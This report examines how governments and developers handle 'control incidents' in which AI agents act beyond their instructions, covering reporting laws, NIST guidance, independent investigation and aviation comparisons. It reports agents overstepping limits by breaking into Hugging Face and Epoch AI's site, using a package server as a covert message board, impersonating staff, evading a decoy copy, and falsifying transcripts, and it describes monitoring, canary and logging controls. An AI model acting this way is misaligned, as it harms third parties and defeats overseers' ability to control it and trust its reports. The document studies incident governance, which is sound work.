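The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's means of human oversight or its explicit or implied limits on the task. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

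By this definition, OpenAI's on-call staff were already looking at a control incident on 27 June. The agents had used a package server as a message board and a route into the network, but staff let the test continue. A shared definition alone would not have required them to stop it. But the agencies also want each organization to write down how it will respond to defined scenarios and to automate those responses where it can. The decision would then have depended less on who was on call that weekend.

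The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes. If a web page contains hidden text telling an agent to email out a customer list, and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed. This helps investigators distinguish between an agent that departed from its task and one that an attacker hijacked.

The agencies list severity scoring as future work. For now, they ask each organization to choose its own criteria and scores, so two laboratories could grade the same escape differently.

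### Evidence, monitoring and restarts

The practices summarized in the National Law Review closely follow the failures of the summer. Under these practices, developers should keep as evidence the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), its intermediate versions, the test environment, the network logs, and the actions that controls rejected. The logs should be time-stamped, resistant to tampering, and complete enough to reconstruct each agent's actions and reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check the analysis. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI agents that read most of the transcripts ran on a model that had taken part in the attack.

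Monitoring should cover the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or the logs. Developers should also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area and touches them. They should treat everything an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

After an incident, the developer should rebuild from versions it has verified, test every control, and write down the risk it accepts by restarting. It should also check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. If OpenAI had replayed the June transcripts before it restarted its tests on 7 July, it would have had to ask whether anyone would notice another message board.

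For incidents during training, the agencies ask for recovery that neither reinforces the bad behavior nor makes later misconduct harder to detect. A developer that simply penalizes a model for writing down a plan to cheat could fail to meet the second condition.

The developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including anyone whose systems the agents only passed through to reach a target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. It should make any report the law requires, then voluntarily give NIST and the NSA the AI-specific details, including those of near misses. It should disclose the incident publicly only after taking these steps.

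Nobody can fine a company for ignoring these practices, but the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

More guidance is coming, but slowly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report, IR 8621, on a meeting of more than 400 people the previous May. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and to examine what AI logs should contain, but the plan sets no deadlines. The revised guide would have one part on cyberattacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

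### Deployers and victims

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the practices serve the companies that cause incidents. It points out that Hugging Face, Services Australia and the US State Department were not training or testing an agent when one reached them. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers.

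The article also objects that the monitoring layers omit identity, meaning the accounts, access tokens and permissions an agent uses inside a customer's business. When a company rents an agent, the vendor holds the transcript, while the company's own systems record which account did what. The developer is told to revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel the rest.

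The article's most practical point is about log retention. It describes keeping logs for 90 days as typical for a business, and OpenAI wrote to Australia about 12 weeks after the breach. Under a 90-day rule, the portal's logs of 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, but the agency's security staff were reviewing them on 18 September. According to the article, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

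Some of this criticism is unfair to the agencies, because victims of an intrusion already have general cybersecurity guidance, much of which applies whether the intruder is a person or an agent. The gap in guidance is wider for deployers. A company that lets an agent send email or change its database, as Replit's customers did, needs to know what to record and when to switch the agent off, but most of the ten practices are written for companies that also control the model.

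### Reports the law requires

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU has separate rules for incidents with high-risk systems. The EU deadlines below come from a code of practice that developers may sign to show they comply, as OpenAI has.

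| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorized access to its weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | As amended, close to California's list | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
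| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
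| Publicity | Reports are exempt from public records requests; annual anonymized summary from 2027 | Annual reports by the office | No routine publication |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The reporting threshold for driverless cars is far lower: a company must report a crash that sends even one person to hospital. The federal regulator publishes the data.

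Under all three laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so it would not have started during the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach. The laws also require developers to report to an authority, but leave it to other laws, or to the developer, to make sure that the victim hears about the incident.

### Applying the thresholds to the Hugging Face attack

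California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organization GovAI. Their conclusion is easy to follow for most of the categories, since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

The deception category is harder to rule out. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the false entries that investigators found were all small experiments, and the law also requires that such an episode show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether this one did. The developer makes the first judgment, because it decides whether to file a report.

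New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar list would raise the same question. In the EU, a break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have given OpenAI five days to report it. But the AI Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though some ran on a public one. GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities, so no one had to settle whether the Act applied.

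None of these deadlines would have made much difference in July, because OpenAI told the public a day after it connected its agents with the attack, sooner than any of the laws require. A duty to report could have made more difference in the weeks before, when staff found the message board and then the captured server. But those findings would probably not have met any of the three thresholds, because nobody had suffered serious harm.

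There were even earlier signs. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller describes evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI's August report described. If OpenAI had noticed and told Hugging Face in May, both companies would have had eight weeks to prepare.

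### The White House demand

On 10 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report cases of out-of-control agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences. It warned that it would not tolerate late notification, inadequate repairs or attempts to avoid responsibility, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. The task force called reporting a mandatory national security duty.

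The demand's legal force is doubtful, although TRT Haber calls it the first binding message to the industry. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that reports of the demand mention no way to check compliance and no penalty. A week later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to send the president its recommendations.

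By mid-November the administration had announced no mandatory rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes reporting of serious incidents, according to the software vendor RadarFirst. Until such a law passes, only political pressure backs the demand, but that pressure can be strong because the same companies sell to the government and have signed its voluntary accord.

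### GovAI's case for independent investigation

GovAI argues that current laws don't reliably bring incidents to light or ensure that anyone learns from them. The first two of its seven proposals would also require developers to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under these proposals, OpenAI's staff would have had to report the message board in June.

The third is an independent investigation of every sufficiently serious incident or near miss. At present the developer decides whether to invite an outside investigator. Redwood Research calls the Hugging Face investigation an excellent precedent, and the investigation corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. But OpenAI had a say in its scope, which left out the company's own conduct. UK AISI was likewise still negotiating the scope of METR's planned review of its July tests when it announced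 the review. An investigator with a legal mandate could set the scope alone and ask to see what staff wrote to one another on 27 June.

Two more proposals would help investigators by requiring developers to preserve specified data and by providing more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. AP's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June, which the research group Transluce found consistent with OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute. A confidential register of the network addresses that each developer uses for tests could help, but it would not identify an agent that acts through someone else's server, as several did.

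GovAI also wants governments to try a safe harbor, limited protection from penalties for companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, regulators would check that they did so, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

These proposals depend heavily on the meaning of "sufficiently serious". If the standard is too high, the law will again miss events like those of June, but too low a standard would overwhelm the few investigators. Even the limited Hugging Face inquiry needed three specialists and a great deal of computing. A sensible rule might require an outside investigation whenever an agent leaves its permitted environment and reaches somebody else's system, and leave other incidents to the developer, with spot checks.

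### Incidents beyond frontier models

The American laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define largely by the computing power used in training. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this is the wrong measure for agents. The damage an agent can do depends on what tools it has, where it works and how much it does alone. A small model with access to a company's payments may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions.

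Matias and Zhang also point to open-weight models, whose developers cannot see what happens on a customer's computer. A reporting duty that falls only on developers will therefore miss most incidents. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices, that adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to everyone who supplies or deploys a system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes users and victims among those who can report.

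A computing threshold has the advantage that a regulator can apply it before anything goes wrong. Autonomy and context are much harder to measure, and every deployer's setup is different. A law could use the model's size to decide who must prepare safety plans, and the harm caused to decide who must report. A deployer would then report that its agent had deleted customers' records, whatever model the agent ran on. This rule would cover many small firms, so the reporting form would have to be short.

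### How aviation divides the work

Proposals for AI incident reporting, such as Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, often cite aviation. The American aviation reporting system grew partly out of a failure to share a near miss. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at TWA.

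The United States now gives three jobs to three separate bodies.

| Job | Who does it in US aviation | Powers and protections | Closest arrangement for AI in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting near misses | The space agency NASA, through its Aviation Safety Reporting System | Removes names and publishes the lessons; pilots who report inadvertent violations within ten days can usually avoid a penalty | Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA; sharing among companies |
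| Investigating accidents | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Can demand evidence and publishes a probable cause; cannot punish anyone or change the rules | Outside researchers whom the developer invites |
| Enforcement | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Can fine companies, suspend licenses and ground aircraft | State attorneys general, who can seek fines |

The separation makes it safer to be candid. A pilot can admit a mistake to NASA because NASA cannot take away her license, and the FAA has agreed not to use her report against her. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can concentrate on the cause. Neither NASA nor the NTSB can ground an aircraft, so the system needs the FAA for that.

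No agency plays the role for AI that NASA plays for aviation. NIST could plausibly receive near-miss reports because it is not a regulator, but the October practices pair it with an intelligence agency and promise no immunity. That same month, another part of the government was threatening companies that reported late. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to report only what it is required to.

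It has no standing investigator either. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major cybersecurity incidents, but the administration cut it in January 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

Aviation investigators also start with better evidence. A crash is hard to miss, but an agent's break-in may leave only a few odd lines in a log. Regulations specify which measurements a flight recorder must store, and no comparable list exists for agents. Pilots also have a personal reason to report incidents, because doing so can help protect their licenses from suspension by the FAA. An engineer who sees an agent using a message board has no license to protect and may put finishing a test ahead of reporting it.

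A government could choose a neutral recipient for incident reports and write a standard list of log fields within a year or so. Building trust would take longer, because companies and their staff would want to see whether officials kept confidential reports away from enforcement.

### Liability, secrecy and security

A developer that reports an incident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The National Law Review therefore suggests that companies run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege can keep the reports out of court. That is normal legal advice, but it could also keep the reports from the engineers at other laboratories who need them most.

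GovAI's safe harbor is meant to answer this objection, and aviation practice suggests what its limits should be. The law could protect a company that reports promptly from penalties, but not from claims by the people it harmed. Hugging Face, for example, could still sue OpenAI using its own logs. A company might report a near miss to escape punishment for carelessness, so the protection should lapse if the company repeats the failure without having fixed it.

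The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about digital threats, was due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Many control incidents are also cybersecurity incidents, so the Act's expiry would make sharing information about them riskier.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets, and a full transcript may contain reasoning that a competitor could learn from. It may also contain users' private data. Participants in NIST's workshop raised this privacy problem, since the prompts and tool records that an investigator wants are often the most sensitive. Regulators can deal with much of this by taking a full confidential report and publishing a shorter one. The public then has to trust that the shorter report is fair, so it matters that its author is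 independent.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against rules under which sharing a warning with competitors accidentally triggers a duty to report, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The first objection seems right, because companies would share less under such rules. The EU's code already deals with the second through staged reporting, with basic facts at the start, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Forum runs an information-sharing agreement among its members, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of how they use it were unclear.

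The best reason to delay publishing an incident is security, because others could exploit a flaw announced before the victim repairs it. The usual practice is to tell the victim at once and the public later. After the repair, this reason mostly disappears, although some details could remain dangerous. OpenAI's agents had studied the published paper about their own test, and future agents could also study an account of how a developer's monitors work.

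### How well voluntary disclosure works

In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, which tests AI systems for misbehavior, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into Epoch's database, and impersonated its staff by name and job title. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they recognized it as a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back twice. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts the incident from reports that both organizations published on the same day.

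Epoch AI, the victim, reported three events in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) and said that the agents accessed no private data. According to Neely, Trajectory admitted that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Companies rarely include such details in public statements, and this one is useful because any small team could have the same weakness. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

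Neely argues that the two organizations were candid because each knew that the other would publish. He compares their reports to the private ship inspections and fire-safety tests that came before regulation, but concedes that two reports are little evidence for such a claim. His explanation applies only when the victim notices the attack, understands it and is willing to write about it. Epoch, which studies AI professionally, was well placed to do this. The Philadelphia police website had only a spam filter, and nobody there could have published a second account.

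OpenAI has also tried to make its disclosures more regular. Under a framework it announced in September, any employee can flag misbehavior and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff decide whether to do so, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a later statement in which OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties. It gave priority to cases where its models may have bypassed security or disrupted a service, and published only anonymized summaries. Anonymity can protect a victim that is still making repairs, but it prevents others from checking the account.

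Outsiders have found incidents that the developers had not announced. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the public records of a web security service to trace agent activity back to at least 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest incidents then known. It links at least some of this activity to OpenAI's agents. The activity was discovered because the agents had used a service that publishes its scans.

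The broadest figures come from Manifold Security, which sells AI security products and so benefits from concern about such incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that Manifold counted 59 publicly known incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents, or about 14, came with a full account of the root cause.

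The true number may be higher, since the count cannot include undisclosed incidents, and nobody knows how many of those there are. A TechRadar contributor puts the total at more than 80, while Mother Jones relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are reviewing tens of thousands of cases, most of which are not known to have caused harm. The numbers differ so much partly because there is no agreed definition of a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents, for example, could be counted as one incident or as one per transcript.

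Manifold also found that only 12% of the disclosures, about seven, gave the exact model and version involved. A hospital or bank that reads one of the other disclosures cannot tell whether it is running the same model.
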